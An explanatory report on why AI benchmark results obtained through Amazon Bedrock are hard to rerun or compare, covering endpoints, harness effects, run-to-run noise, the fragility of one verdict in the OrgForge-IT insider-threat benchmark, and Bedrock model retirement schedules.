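# Repeating and comparing AI evaluations run on closed models through a single cloud platform

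## How hosted models are served, and what repeating an evaluation means

An AI evaluation, or benchmark, is a fixed set of tasks for AI models, with a rule for scoring the answers. Most of the strongest language models run on company servers, so researchers test them by sending questions over the internet through an API (application programming interface), the set of commands by which one program calls another. Some studies call every model through a single cloud service, as OrgForge-IT did with Amazon Bedrock. This gives all the models the same interface and access terms, but it limits the study to models the service carries and ties the results to servers that the researcher can't inspect or keep from changing. Whether anyone else can repeat the study depends on what ran on those servers and whether it is still running there.

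### Developers, hosts and platforms

Training a model produces its weights, the numbers, often many billions of them, that a computer uses to turn a prompt into an answer. The company that trained the model, such as Anthropic, Google or OpenAI, is its developer. The company whose servers run the model and answer requests is its host, which may or may not be the developer. If the developer does not release the weights, the model is closed and outsiders can only send it requests. Anyone with the hardware, including competing hosts, can download and run an open-weight model.

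A developer's own service for calling its models is a first-party API. A managed platform, such as Bedrock, offers closed and open-weight models from several developers through one account and one API. OpenAI offered its closed model GPT-6 Astra through its own API, Microsoft Azure and Bedrock, according to its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*. Epoch AI, a research group that runs benchmarks independently of the developers, found that Bedrock also offered OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss. A model's name therefore does not fully identify what a researcher tested. It is more useful to name the endpoint, which is one model as served by one host under one identifier, with that host's software and settings. GPT-6 Astra on Azure and GPT-6 Astra on Bedrock are two endpoints, even if the weights are the same.

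The model identifier also matters. A snapshot identifier names one dated version of a model, whereas an alias is a name that the provider can reassign to a newer version. *clembench* (Chalamalasetti, Götze and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark of conversational games, lists the versions tested, including gpt-4 in version 0314, so readers know which GPT-4 played. Versions sold under one product name can differ noticeably. *Results*, the score table from ARC Prize, the foundation behind the ARC-AGI reasoning tests, lists DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 72.9% on ARC-AGI-2 in September 2026 and a version stamped 1017 at 78.1% in October. Some of the difference may be chance, but a researcher who had recorded only the product name could not tell a colleague which version to call.

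Using one managed platform is practical because evaluators need only one client program, one bill and one data-protection agreement for all the models. The agreement covers the test questions, which matters when they are secret or contain personal records. Epoch AI calls it tedious to write a separate connection for every provider. It adds that developers' own APIs often come with weaker data-security guarantees than third-party ones, so evaluators may avoid the developers' APIs for private benchmarks. A shared interface also removes some differences in how requests reach the models. Other tools provide one as well. The programs LiteLLM and Inspect AI translate one request format into many, and the service OpenRouter forwards requests to other companies' hosts. Epoch AI warns that every such layer can introduce bugs, and a managed platform's common API is also such a layer.

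### One question, from the harness to the host and back

GPQA-Diamond is a test of 198 science questions with four possible answers each. Each question starts in the harness, the code that sends the questions, sets the parameters and scores the answers. The harness pastes the question into a template and may precede it with a system message, a general instruction such as "You are a helpful assistant." Epoch AI compared four published implementations of this simple test and found four different templates and three different default temperatures (0, 0.5 and 1).

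Temperature, T, controls how random the answer is. At each step the model assigns every possible next token (a word or a piece of one) a number z, and the serving software picks token *i* with probability exp(z_i/T) divided by the sum of exp(z_j/T) over all tokens. At T = 1 these are the model's own probabilities. As T falls towards zero, the software picks the highest-scoring token almost every time, though even temperature zero does not guarantee identical answers from a shared server. When Epoch AI varied the prompts and temperatures for gpt-oss, the average scores ranged from 74% to 80%. If we treat the 198 questions as a random sample, a score near 77% has a standard error of √(0.77 × 0.23 / 198), or about three percentage points, so a six-point spread is hard to distinguish from chance. Epoch AI saw variation of the same size without changing the implementation. Differences between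 repeated identical requests to an unchanged endpoint are called run-to-run noise.

The harness sends the prompt and parameters to the API. If a parameter is unset, the host uses its own default, which can differ from other hosts' defaults. Some hosts do not accept every parameter. A setting can also fail to reach the model correctly. When Epoch AI called gpt-oss on Bedrock through OpenRouter, the reasoning-effort setting did not arrive correctly, and the model performed the same at all three levels. Someone looking only at the scores might have concluded that more reasoning does not help this model.

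A managed platform may run a model in data centres in several regions, and either the caller or the platform chooses which region handles a request. Regions can differ in hardware and in the models they offer. The host may run a content filter, typically a separate classifier, that can block the prompt before it reaches the model. The serving software then uses a chat template to turn the messages into a single stream of text in the format the developer trained the model on. At this stage the developer or the host may add instructions hidden from the caller, such as the current date or a safety rule. Epoch AI lists outdated chat templates among the reasons one model scores differently on different hosts.

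The host may keep the model's weights at the numerical precision the developer used or round them to fewer bits each, which is called quantization. Quantization saves memory and can change answers. The serving software may be a public engine, such as vLLM or SGLang, or a private variant of one. Epoch AI reports that the way a host splits a model across several processors also has a small but measurable effect. Existing methods for detecting quantization from outside require a correctly installed local copy of the model for comparison, knowledge of the host's engine, and control of settings such as the random seed, which not every host exposes. Outsiders cannot use these methods on a closed model because they have no local copy of it.

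The model generates its answer token by token until it finishes or reaches the output limit. Models that reason at length before answering can reach that limit before finishing. The larger gpt-oss model, with 120 billion parameters, needs more than 32,000 tokens to run GPQA-Diamond properly, and Epoch AI excluded hosts whose output limits were too low. A content filter may also cut or replace the text before it is returned. The evaluation harness then uses a pattern-matching rule to find the letter A, B, C or D, and it marks a right answer in an unexpected format as wrong unless the rule allows for that format.

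A published score therefore applies to a particular combination of weights, serving setup, harness and date. The serving setup is everything on the host's side, including precision, software, hidden instructions, filters, defaults, output limit and region. The date matters because the developer or the host can change the weights or the setup without changing the identifier. Researchers call the resulting change in an endpoint's behaviour "drift". Someone who downloads an open-weight model and freezes the software around it can largely ignore the date. Someone testing a closed model controls the harness and can record the date, but knows little about the weights and serving setup beyond their names. This remains true when every model is tested through one platform, because the request format is uniform but the templates, defaults and limits behind it can still differ between models.

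### One model with two scores on ARC-AGI-3

Scores on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar turn-based games that come without instructions, can depend heavily on the harness. *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes ARC Prize's November 2026 announcement that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 100% with one harness and 70.3% with another. ARC Prize had described both harnesses two months earlier in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Its Standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface, and between moves the model keeps only the notes it has chosen to write. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that the developer built for its own model. For Astra, it preserves the model's internal reasoning (which OpenAI does not show to callers) between requests and condenses long histories, a step called compaction.

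Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, gives the paired scores for GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon, and the Standard score for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. The other figures below come from ARC Prize.

| Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% (ARC Prize names no harness) |

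Fable 5.2 is eleven points ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra in the left-hand column and two points behind in the right-hand one, so the harness affects the models' ranking as well as their scores. It also affects how much other settings matter. GPT-6 Astra's score ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% with the Standard harness, depending on how much reasoning ARC Prize requested, but stayed between 96.7% and 99.9% at every level with the Provider Adapter.

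OpenAI had made this point in July with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes running the model with its reasoning kept between moves and compaction switched on. The Decoder reported that the model had scored 7.8% on the official harness, which discarded that reasoning after each action. OpenAI argued that a benchmark always measures a model together with the technical setup around it. ARC Prize replied that only a standard setup without provider-specific settings allows a fair comparison. Both positions are reasonable, since a standard setup shows how models compare on equal terms, while a developer's own setup shows how well its model does with the tools made for it. ARC Prize now says it will report and label both kinds of score. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*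 attributes the gap between GPT-6 Astra's two scores to the software around the model, since the weights were the same in both runs.

In a study confined to one managed platform, a common interface can lower models' scores, and by different amounts. Developers' own figures, collected by Epoch AI, support this. OpenAI reports gains of up to 3% on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified from using its newer API instead of the widely copied older format. MiniMax, a Chinese developer, reports a difference of 23 percentage points on tau-bench, a test of simulated customer service. Both companies have an interest in customers using their own interfaces. ARC-AGI-3 is close to a worst case, since its games are long and a model that loses its earlier reasoning has to start over. For single questions like those in GPQA-Diamond, the choice of prompt typically matters little with modern reasoning models.

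### Re-analysis, rerun and replication

People who say they have repeated an evaluation may have done any of three different things. One is re-analysis of the stored outputs. This needs the models' raw answers, the answer key and the scoring code, but no access to the tested models, so it remains possible after retirement, the date after which a host refuses requests for a model. Clembench, built by Chalamalasetti and colleagues, suits re-analysis because its harness records every game and scoring uses those records. However, the program that referees the games rejects moves with even slight formatting errors and aborts the game after some failed retries. A later researcher can count the aborted games differently but cannot learn how they would have ended. Where a second language model grades the answers, as in the factual test SimpleQA, regrading them again depends on an endpoint.

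A rerun sends the same prompts to the same endpoint. It requires the exact prompts, the same version of the harness, every parameter, an account with access, money for the calls and, above all, a live endpoint. According to Blankvoort's *The benefits of open-source AI* (2026), OpenAI released Codex, a closed model for writing code, in August 2021 and announced its withdrawal in March 2023, after nearly a hundred papers had used it. Blankvoort writes that all of those papers lost their reproducibility, which is too strong for any whose outputs were kept. Blankvoort proposes that researchers use open models and keep their own copies, but they would need to keep the serving software and settings as well as the weights. Even with a live endpoint, if a single rerun gives a different score, a researcher needs several runs close together at each date to tell drift from noise.

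A replication tests the same claim with other models or hosts. It requires the test set and a claim general enough to apply to them, but not the original endpoint. A different result is ambiguous, because the original may have been wrong or the new model may behave differently.

An older distinction helps clarify what each kind of repetition can confirm. *Three Dimensions of Reproducibility in Natural Language Processing*, by Cohen, Xia and colleagues, separates repeating an experiment from reaching the same outcome, and divides outcomes into values, findings and conclusions. A value is a number, such as GPT-6.2 Astra's 70.3%. A finding is a relationship between values, such as Fable 5.2 outscoring Astra on the Standard harness. A conclusion is a broader statement inferred from findings, such as that current models can learn the rules of an unfamiliar game. The terms "replicability" and "reproducibility"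 are easy to confuse. Cohen and colleagues use "replicability" for the ability to rerun the original experiment. Two of them had earlier co-written a journal editorial whose definitions of the two terms they then had to swap.

Their own work shows that values can be hard to reproduce even when no host is involved. Two of their papers measured how often negation occurs in the same collection of texts, and the results differed by a factor of about two. When they later repeated the second experiment, which they describe as completely replicable, they could not reproduce its result.

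A re-analysis should reproduce the published values exactly; if it doesn't, something is wrong with the scoring code or the records. A rerun can at best reproduce them to within the noise, though a finding that rests on a large gap should still hold. A replication is not expected to match the values, so it tests the findings and conclusions instead. A paper that ranks a dozen named closed models consists almost entirely of values and findings about those models, so once every host has retired them, it can be checked only by re-analysis.

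## Published benchmarks confined to Amazon Bedrock

*OrgForge-IT* (Flynt, 2026) tests how well language models can spot employees who endanger their own company. It ranks ten models, all called through Bedrock. The data and harness are public, so outsiders can inspect everything about the test except what ran on Amazon's servers.

### Ten models and a fictional company

A program simulates a company for 51 days and produces 2,904 log records of logins, emails, chat messages and file transfers, of which only 106 come from wrongdoing. The program sets every fact and a language model writes only the wording of the messages, so the logs cannot contradict the answer key. Three employees are threats. Jordan carelessly leaves a password in submitted code, a disgruntled Tasha looks through other departments' work, and Jax steals company data. Jax also telephones a colleague, Chris, and 17 minutes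 later someone signs in to Chris's account from an unfamiliar computer. Chris is the victim of that attack, so a good detector should clear him.

The model under test first reads records from before anyone misbehaves, so any employee it flags is a false alarm. It then reads the main records a week at a time and escalates anyone who shows at least two warning signs. Finally, it reads the full history of each escalated employee and returns a verdict of innocent, suspicious or likely threat. Jordan shows only one warning sign, so the published table only includes the models' scores on Tasha and Jax.

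Every request ran at temperature 0 through Bedrock's Converse API, which takes the same format for all models. Flynt used only Bedrock for "a consistent API surface and reproducible access conditions across all runs", and left out GPT-4o and Gemini because Bedrock did not offer them. The harness can test any other Bedrock model and add its scores to the table automatically, but adding Gemini would require writing a new connection.

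The table shows F1 scores. Precision, P, is the share of accusations that are correct, and recall, R, is the share of wrongdoers found. F1 combines them as 2PR/(P + R).

| Models | Weights | Escalation F1 | Verdict F1 | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Devstral 2 123B (Mistral) | open | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.021 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | closed | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.021 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 (Anthropic) | closed | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.021 |
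| DeepSeek v3.2, Mistral Large 675B, GLM-5 (Zhipu AI) | open | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.021 |
| Qwen3-Coder (Alibaba) | open | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.023 |
| Llama 4 Maverick (Meta) | open | 0.57 | 0.80 | 0.063 |
| Llama 3.3 70B (Meta) | open | 0.09 | 0.80 | 0.813 |

The column of weights, which is not in Flynt's table, shows that seven of the ten models have published weights. The three closed models all come from Anthropic, so the results can show that Opus did better than Sonnet and Haiku, but not how Anthropic's closed models compare with those of any other company. Bedrock's catalogue only partly explains this gap, since it includes Amazon's own closed Nova models, which Flynt did not test.

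The most robust result is the false-alarm rate in the last column. Llama 3.3 70B raised false alarms about 39 of 48 innocent employees, while most of the other models did so for only one. A gap this large would probably survive a rerun, and a security team could not use a detector that flags most innocent employees. Flynt rightly argues that a leaderboard should print this rate beside the verdict score, which is the same whether a model raises many false alarms or few.

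### One verdict on one employee

Flynt sorts the models into two tiers by their verdict scores. The tiers differ only in the verdict on Chris, a fictional employee. All ten models caught both Tasha and Jax, so their recall is 1. Eight also accused Chris, which gives them two correct detections and one false accusation, so their precision is 2/3 and their F1 is 2 × (2/3) × 1 / (2/3 + 1) = 0.80. Opus and Devstral cleared Chris, so their precision and F1 are both 1.0.

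Suppose each model clears victims like Chris at some underlying rate. Using an exact 95% interval, one success in one attempt is compatible with any rate from 2.5% to 100%, and one failure with any rate from 0% to 97.5%. The two ranges overlap almost completely. Eight models from six developers made the same mistake, which suggests that the case is hard. The results are much weaker evidence about which of the ten models would do best with the next victim.

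Flynt nevertheless looks for causes. Opus cleared Chris and the smaller models in its family did not, which suggests that size helps. But Mistral's 123-billion-parameter Devstral cleared him and its 675-billion-parameter model did not, so Flynt adds that training for software engineering helps too. Qwen3-Coder also has that training and accused him, so Flynt concludes that a model needs both size and the training. Any of these explanations may be true, but a single changed verdict would break the pattern.

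The scoring rule adds to the fragility because it counts "suspicious" as an accusation, just like "likely threat". DeepSeek rated Chris suspicious but correctly labelled him a victim of social engineering, while Mistral Large and GLM-5 rated him a likely threat. A human analyst would react very differently to these answers, but each lowers the model's score by the same 0.20. Counting only "likely threat" as an accusation might raise DeepSeek's score, but some models could lose a correct detection.

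However, Flynt reworded the prompt for Opus, Devstral, Sonnet and Haiku, and none of their verdict scores changed, which is some evidence that the split is not just due to phrasing. With a conversational prompt, all four models did lose credit for reconstructing Jax's theft of files, because they described it in their own words and the harness accepts only exact labels.

Flynt also claims that outputs at temperature 0 are deterministic, so a rerun on the same data will give identical results. Only Opus and Devstral were run twice; the other eight models were run once. Opus and Devstral each gave the same verdicts both times, but two matching runs are weak evidence, because a model that changed its verdict on Chris one time in five would still give matching verdicts in two runs 68% of the time.

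### Four more studies on the same platform

Researchers in different fields chose Bedrock in 2026, sometimes for strong reasons. Palacios, Neeley and colleagues (2026), in *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI That De-identification Systems and Their Gold Standards*, asked eight models to remove names, dates and other identifying details from 100 patient notes at a Texas children's hospital. Bedrock let them do this under a health-privacy agreement that forbids keeping the prompts or training on them. The best model, Sonnet 4.6, reached an F1 of 0.918, compared with 0.779 for a purpose-built system from Stanford. The hospital cannot share the notes, so outsiders could not rerun the study even with access to the same endpoints.

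Suresh Babu and Indukuri (2026), in *Binding Drift in Multi-Step Tool-Augmented Agents*, studied agents that carry out office tasks in several steps. An agent might find a customer's account, add a note to it and then email its owner. They planted the wrong account at the start and counted the wrong actions that followed. Locking the agent to its first choice of account, an obvious safeguard, raised the number of wrong actions from 907 to 2,746.

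*Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (Ovcharov, 2026) tests whether models can guess the answers to an exam for Ukrainian judges when they see only the four options and not the question. If a model picks the right answer more often than chance and its preference for certain positions would explain, the wording of the options hints at the answer. Ovcharov removed the items that Claude Haiku 4.5 could guess this way, which left 8,128 of 11,990. GPT-5.6 still answered 51.5% of the remaining items correctly without seeing the question.

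In the remaining paper, *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization*, Feng, Mao and colleagues (2026) gave eight models mathematical statements with translations into Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. The models had to mark every place where a translation changed the meaning.

| Study | Date | Closed models on Bedrock | Developers of the open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
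| Flynt | published March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 4.5 | Alibaba, DeepSeek, Meta, Mistral, Zhipu AI |
| Palacios and colleagues | run 30 May to 28 June 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8, Sonnet 4.6 | DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot, OpenAI, Zhipu AI |
| Suresh Babu and Indukuri | run 6 to 10 July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5, Haiku 4.5; Nova Premier, Nova 2 Lite, Nova Micro | Meta |
| Ovcharov | run in August 2026 | GPT-5.6; Claude Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 4.5; Nova Pro, Nova 2 Lite, Nova Micro | Alibaba, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, Mistral |
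| Feng and colleagues | published October 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.6 Sol; Claude Opus 5, Opus 4.8 | DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot, Zhipu AI |

None of the five studies called a Gemini model or an xAI Grok model through Bedrock. The last column also shows why counting developers can mislead. OpenAI appears in the hospital study only through its open-weight gpt-oss models, and Google appears in the legal study's Bedrock runs only through the small open-weight Gemma 3. Results from these models tell us little about the closed models that most of the two companies' customers use.

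All four of the later papers give the exact Bedrock identifiers, but some identifiers are more specific than others. The one for Haiku 4.5 includes a date, 20251001, while the one for Sonnet 4.6 has none. Palacios and colleagues called Sonnet 4.6 with the prefix "us." and Ovcharov with "eu.", so the two studies used different endpoints. The prefix sets the group of regions that may handle the request, and it is required. The hospital team's requests to the Claude models failed without it, and a later researcher who copied only the bare name might wrongly conclude that the model was no longer available. Feng and colleagues used "global.openai.gpt-6-astra", which includes neither a date nor a specific geographic area.

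Ovcharov expects several of the names to eventually point to newer versions. Palacios and colleagues warn that an endpoint can change even while its identifier stays the same, so they limit their results to those endpoints during those four weeks. This is a more realistic way to read a Bedrock score than Flynt's "reproducible access conditions", which last only as long as Bedrock keeps offering a model unchanged.

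### OpenAI's arrival and Gemini's absence

OpenAI's closed models reached Bedrock in preview on 28 April 2026 and in general release on 1 June, weeks after OrgForge-IT appeared. Flynt chose only from models available on Bedrock, and by the summer that rule would have allowed a different comparison. The hospital study's main runs began on 30 May, two days before general release, and ended on 4 June. By August Ovcharov could call GPT-5.6 alongside Claude and Nova, and in the mathematics study the two OpenAI models ranked first and second at finding errors.

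A platform limits which models a study can include, but researchers also choose among the available models, for reasons of cost or convenience that they may not state. Suresh Babu and Indukuri ran their agents five weeks after the general release and included no OpenAI model, open or closed. They describe their eight models as running from small to frontier, but the newest Claude among them was Opus 4.5, whose identifier is dated November 2025. The hospital team had used Opus 4.8 on the same platform the month before Suresh Babu and Indukuri's run.

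Gemini still seems to be missing from Bedrock in December 2026, though the evidence is indirect. Ovcharov tested Gemini 3.1 Pro in November through Vertex AI, Google's own cloud service. Oracle's cloud also sells Gemini. Amazon has meanwhile added more of Google's open-weight models. 최 (2026), in *AWS, 유럽 소버린 클라우드에 구글 '젬마4' 정식 제공*, reported for the Korean outlet iNews24 in September that Bedrock now offers three sizes of Gemma 4 in Amazon's separate European cloud, where a single German region handles all requests. It therefore seems that researchers cannot compare the closed models of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google through Bedrock alone.

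### Unequal settings behind one interface

The later studies ran into several differences between models despite using a single platform, the plainest being whether a model accepts a temperature setting. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 both reject it on Bedrock. Palacios et al. and Ovcharov each left the setting out for the one model that rejected it and ran the others at temperature 0. Flynt's harness sends temperature 0 with its requests, so it would need a change before it could test Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.6. Suresh Babu and Indukuri avoided the problem by not setting a temperature for any model, but a rerun would use the same temperatures only if Bedrock's defaults had not changed.

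Control over reasoning is also uneven. Feng and colleagues set reasoning effort to medium for the OpenAI models, Kimi K3 and both versions of Opus, and left DeepSeek, GLM-5 and MiniMax at their defaults. Each developer defines "medium" itself, so even the five models with that setting may have done very different amounts of reasoning. The requests also went through two Bedrock interfaces, one for the OpenAI models and Kimi and another for the rest. This may explain why Ovcharov could not set reasoning effort for GPT-5.6 on Bedrock, while Feng and colleagues did so for what appears to be the same model.

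Usage limits can also affect the data. In Ovcharov's first round of tests, Pixtral Large, a Mistral model, appeared to leave 71 requests unanswered. Bedrock had rejected 67 of these because of a quota, and the harness had recorded the errors as empty replies. Ovcharov excluded unanswered items from the score. Counting them as wrong would have lowered Pixtral's score for a reason unrelated to the model.

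The cause of gpt-oss's failures is harder to identify. In the hospital study, the smaller version cut its output short. The larger one had a precision of 0.198 with the basic prompt and 0.924 with a prompt that warned against removing too much. Palacios and colleagues attributed these failures to something other than skill at the task. They called the models only on Bedrock, so they could not tell a weakness of the model from a fault in how Bedrock served it. Someone else could find out by running gpt-oss on another machine, which is not possible with Claude.

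These studies are also relevant to Flynt's claim about identical reruns. Suresh Babu and Indukuri warn that output at temperature 0 can still change when the provider changes something on its side. Palacios and colleagues add that it can differ even between identical requests, in part because of how the hardware does arithmetic. The hospital team ran Sonnet 4.6 five times at temperature 0 on ten notes, and the model removed between 310 and 329 pieces of text that the answer key did not mark as identifying. F1 ranged from 0.905 to 0.910. It varied more, from 0.890 to 0.942, for a two-model pipeline that ended with Opus 4.8, which accepts no temperature setting.

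In a larger check for the legal study, Ovcharov ran the 8,128 items twice in November on both Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6 through Anthropic's own API, again without the questions. Haiku gave the same letter both times on every item, and Sonnet changed its answer on 132, or 1.6%. Haiku's letters differed from its August answers on Bedrock for 5.3% of items, and Sonnet's for 6.7%. Either the host or the three months in between could account for the extra difference. The overall scores hardly changed, going from 0.204 to 0.206 for Haiku and from 0.320 to 0.321 for Sonnet.

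Changes to single answers cancel out over 8,128 items, but in OrgForge-IT one changed verdict on Chris moves a model from one tier to the other. Verdicts may change less often in OrgForge-IT than answers do in the 8,128-item test, where a model has to answer without seeing the question and is often choosing between near-equal guesses. Flynt's data are not enough to establish this, and eight of the models have no second run.

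### What a missing developer does to a ranking

All five benchmarks score each model independently, so adding or removing a model does not change the other models' scores or their relative order. It can change a model's place in the table, and any claim about which model is best or what current models can do.

In the mathematics study, GPT-6 Astra was best at finding errors, with an F1 of 47.8%, followed by GPT-5.6 Sol (42.7%), Kimi K3 (38.7%) and Claude Opus 5 (31.9%). If Bedrock had still lacked OpenAI's closed models, as it did in March, the same experiment would have put Kimi K3 first. Every reported score would have been correct, but readers would have wrongly concluded that an open-weight Chinese model beat the best closed one and that the best available score was nine points lower than it was.

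Adding a model can raise the best score but never lower it, so a finding that some model succeeded is safer than a finding that none could. Sonnet 4.6 beat Stanford's purpose-built system on the hospital's notes, and testing more models can't change that. Feng and colleagues write that current models cannot yet match the detail of their human annotations, but they tested eight models and no Gemini, so one strong addition could prove them wrong. In Flynt's results, two models cleared Chris, which will stay true however many models are added, but the claim that only two can do it applies just to the ten tested.

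A missing developer can distort the results more when a leaderboard ranks models by how often they beat the others. One such measure, the mean win rate, is the share of the other models that a given model beats on each test, averaged over all the tests. Suppose a platform carries only models A and B, and A beats B on two tests out of three. A's mean win rate is 0.67 and B's is 0.33. The platform then adds C and D, and the four models finish as follows.

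| Model | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 | Win rate with A and B only | Win rate with all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1st | 1st | 4th | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| B | 2nd | 2nd | 1st | 0.33 | 0.78 |
| C | 3rd | 3rd | 2nd | – | 0.44 |
| D | 4th | 4th | 3rd | – | 0.11 |

A beats all three rivals on the first two tests and none on the third, so its rate is (1 + 1 + 0)/3 = 0.67. B beats two of its three rivals on each of the first two tests and all three on the last, so its rate is (2/3 + 2/3 + 1)/3 = 0.78. B now leads, although neither model has changed and A still beats B on two of the three tests. The added models make A's one bad result look worse, because A now loses to three models on that test instead of one. Whether A or B ranks higher therefore depends on which other models the platform sells.

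Some summary figures in the five papers also depend on the mix of models, though none of the papers ranks models this way. Suresh Babu and Indukuri report that locking an agent to its first choice tripled the number of wrong actions. Their counts for each model give a ratio of 2.5 for Amazon's three models, 3.1 for Meta's two and 3.9 for Anthropic's three. A study with more Anthropic models and fewer Amazon models would have reported a larger effect. That the lock increases wrong actions is more certain than the size of the increase, because it did so for all eight models and each model was compared with itself. Suresh Babu and Indukuri caution that other providers' models may behave differently.

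Correlations across models have the same weakness. Ovcharov found that the more often a model's guesses agreed with Haiku's, the more its score fell when Haiku's easy items were removed. The correlation was 0.89 across twelve models, but 0.58 without Llama 3.1 8B, which answered A to almost everything.

Ovcharov's study is also the only one of the five to show how results changed when a researcher added models from outside Bedrock. In August, only two of the twelve models that had played no part in the filtering could still score well from the answers alone. After allowing for each model's habit of favouring certain positions, GPT-5.6 scored 26.5 points above the level expected without the question, and Sonnet 4.6 scored 8.1 points above it. A higher score means that a model is better at exploiting badly written answers. In November, Ovcharov added five models through Vertex AI and Azure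 AI Foundry, Microsoft's managed platform. Gemini 3.1 Pro came second with 24.0 points and GPT-5.4 third with 10.5, which moved Sonnet from second place to fourth. The new results strengthened the main finding because they showed that Haiku's filter, which in August had failed mainly against one OpenAI model, failed almost as badly against one of Google's.

The models in the wider comparison ran under different settings. Azure's content filter blocked four requests to gpt-oss out of 8,128, too few to matter much. Gemini's reasoning setting matters more. Ovcharov ran Gemini at the low level, while GPT-5.6 had run at its default because Bedrock gave no way to change it. On a smaller sample, Gemini scored about six points higher at its own default than at the low level. A gain of that size would put it ahead of GPT-5.6, but the estimate is too uncertain to establish which model scores higher.

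## Platform records: who can still call a model, and for how long

To rerun one of these Bedrock studies, a researcher needs an account that can still call the same models. Amazon Web Services (AWS), the Amazon division that runs Bedrock, publishes when each model is released, closes to new customers and becomes unavailable. Model developers and other platforms publish similar records. From these dates we can work out who can repeat a study today and roughly how long they will be able to.

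### Active, Legacy and End-of-Life

Every model on Bedrock is in one of three states. New and existing customers can call an Active model. Only existing customers can call a Legacy model, which has a removal date. After that date the model is retired, which Bedrock calls End-of-Life (EOL), and requests fail unless the customer has a private arrangement with the developer. Bedrock does not forward failed requests to a newer model, which helps researchers because an error is easier to notice than a silent substitution. The cut-off can come late. Slides on Speaker Deck show a call to Claude 3 Sonnet still working in October 2025, after its EOL date.

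Models launched before 7 September 2026 come under AWS's *Model lifecycle (Legacy)*. They stay on Bedrock for at least 12 months and normally spend at least their last six months there as Legacy. Under AWS's *Model lifecycle*, the terms for later models are on each model's card, a page of technical details and conditions. The card can give an earliest end-of-life (EOL) date, and it sets a notice period of either six months, which most models get, or 45 days. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol has no earliest EOL date on Bedrock and follows OpenAI's own rules, which allow shorter notice for safety or compliance reasons.

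For someone checking a published result, the Legacy date often matters more than the EOL date. From the Legacy date, new customers can't get access to the model, and existing customers may lose access after 15 days of inactivity. A lab that ran a benchmark in spring may therefore be unable to rerun it in autumn, even though other customers are still using the model. A request every two weeks would probably keep the account active at almost no cost, but the lab would have to start before it knew it needed a rerun.

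Longer notice gives existing customers more time to finish their work but leaves newcomers less time to start using a model. If a model stays available for L months and the notice lasts N months, newcomers can start using it only in the first L − N months. With the minimum of 12 months' availability and six months' notice, newcomers have six months to start. With 45 days' notice, they would have ten and a half months, but existing customers would have only those 45 days to finish their work.

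The price can also rise. After at least three months as Legacy, a model enters what AWS calls public extended access, when the developer sets the price and customers should expect to pay more. Rerunning the same requests in the last months before EOL may therefore cost more than the original study.

A model's state can also differ by region. Claude 3 Haiku reached EOL on 10 September 2026 in Tokyo and the United States, on 13 November in Seoul, Mumbai and Singapore, and on 27 November in Canada. In Seoul, Mumbai and Singapore, AWS dates the model's Legacy period only from 10 October, 34 days before EOL. Customers there had some warning because the model had already reached EOL in Tokyo and the United States, but the dates suggest that AWS normally gives six months' notice and that a research plan should not depend on it.

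### The ten OrgForge-IT models in November 2026

On 30 September 2026, AWS moved 26 open-weight models to Legacy status and set their end-of-life date for 30 March 2027. Three of them are in OrgForge-IT, including Devstral 2, one of the two models that cleared Chris.

| OrgForge-IT models | On AWS's Legacy list in early November 2026? | EOL date on Bedrock |
|---|---|---|
| Devstral 2 123B, Llama 4 Maverick, Llama 3.3 70B | yes | 30 March 2027 |
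| Claude Opus 4.6 | no | not before 5 February 2027 |
| Qwen3-Coder (the Next version) | no | not before 4 February 2027 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | no | not before 16 October 2026 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek v3.2, Mistral Large 675B, GLM-5 | no | none announced |

New customers therefore can't rerun at least three of the ten rows through Bedrock. According to AWS's *Mistral AI Devstral 2 now available on Amazon Bedrock* (2026), the model arrived on 18 February 2026, so new customers had a little over seven months to start using it. OrgForge-IT appeared in March, which left its readers about six months. Three of the six open-weight models that AWS announced in February in *Amazon Bedrock adds support for six fully-managed open weights models* (2026) were also Legacy by the end of September.

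The number of lost rows depends on which Qwen model Flynt tested. The results table lists it only as "Qwen3-Coder", which could refer to any of three models Bedrock has carried. The versions with 30 billion and 480 billion parameters became Legacy on 30 September. The third, Qwen3-Coder-Next, was still Active in November, according to AWS's *Qwen3 Coder Next*. In the discussion of the results, Flynt says Qwen3-Coder-Next was added to test whether training on code explains Devstral's success. This is good evidence that three rows were lost rather than four, though the paper gives no Bedrock identifier to confirm it.

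The evidence that the other seven rows are still open is direct for two of the Claude models. AWS's *Claude Opus 4.6* gives only a minimum EOL date, and AWS's *Claude Haiku 4.5* lists that model as Active. In late November, Anthropic's *Claude on Amazon Bedrock (bedrock-runtime)* marked several older models as deprecated, but not Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 or Haiku 4.5. DeepSeek v3.2, Mistral Large and GLM-5 appear in AWS's November catalogue, *Models at a glance*, and not on the Legacy list.

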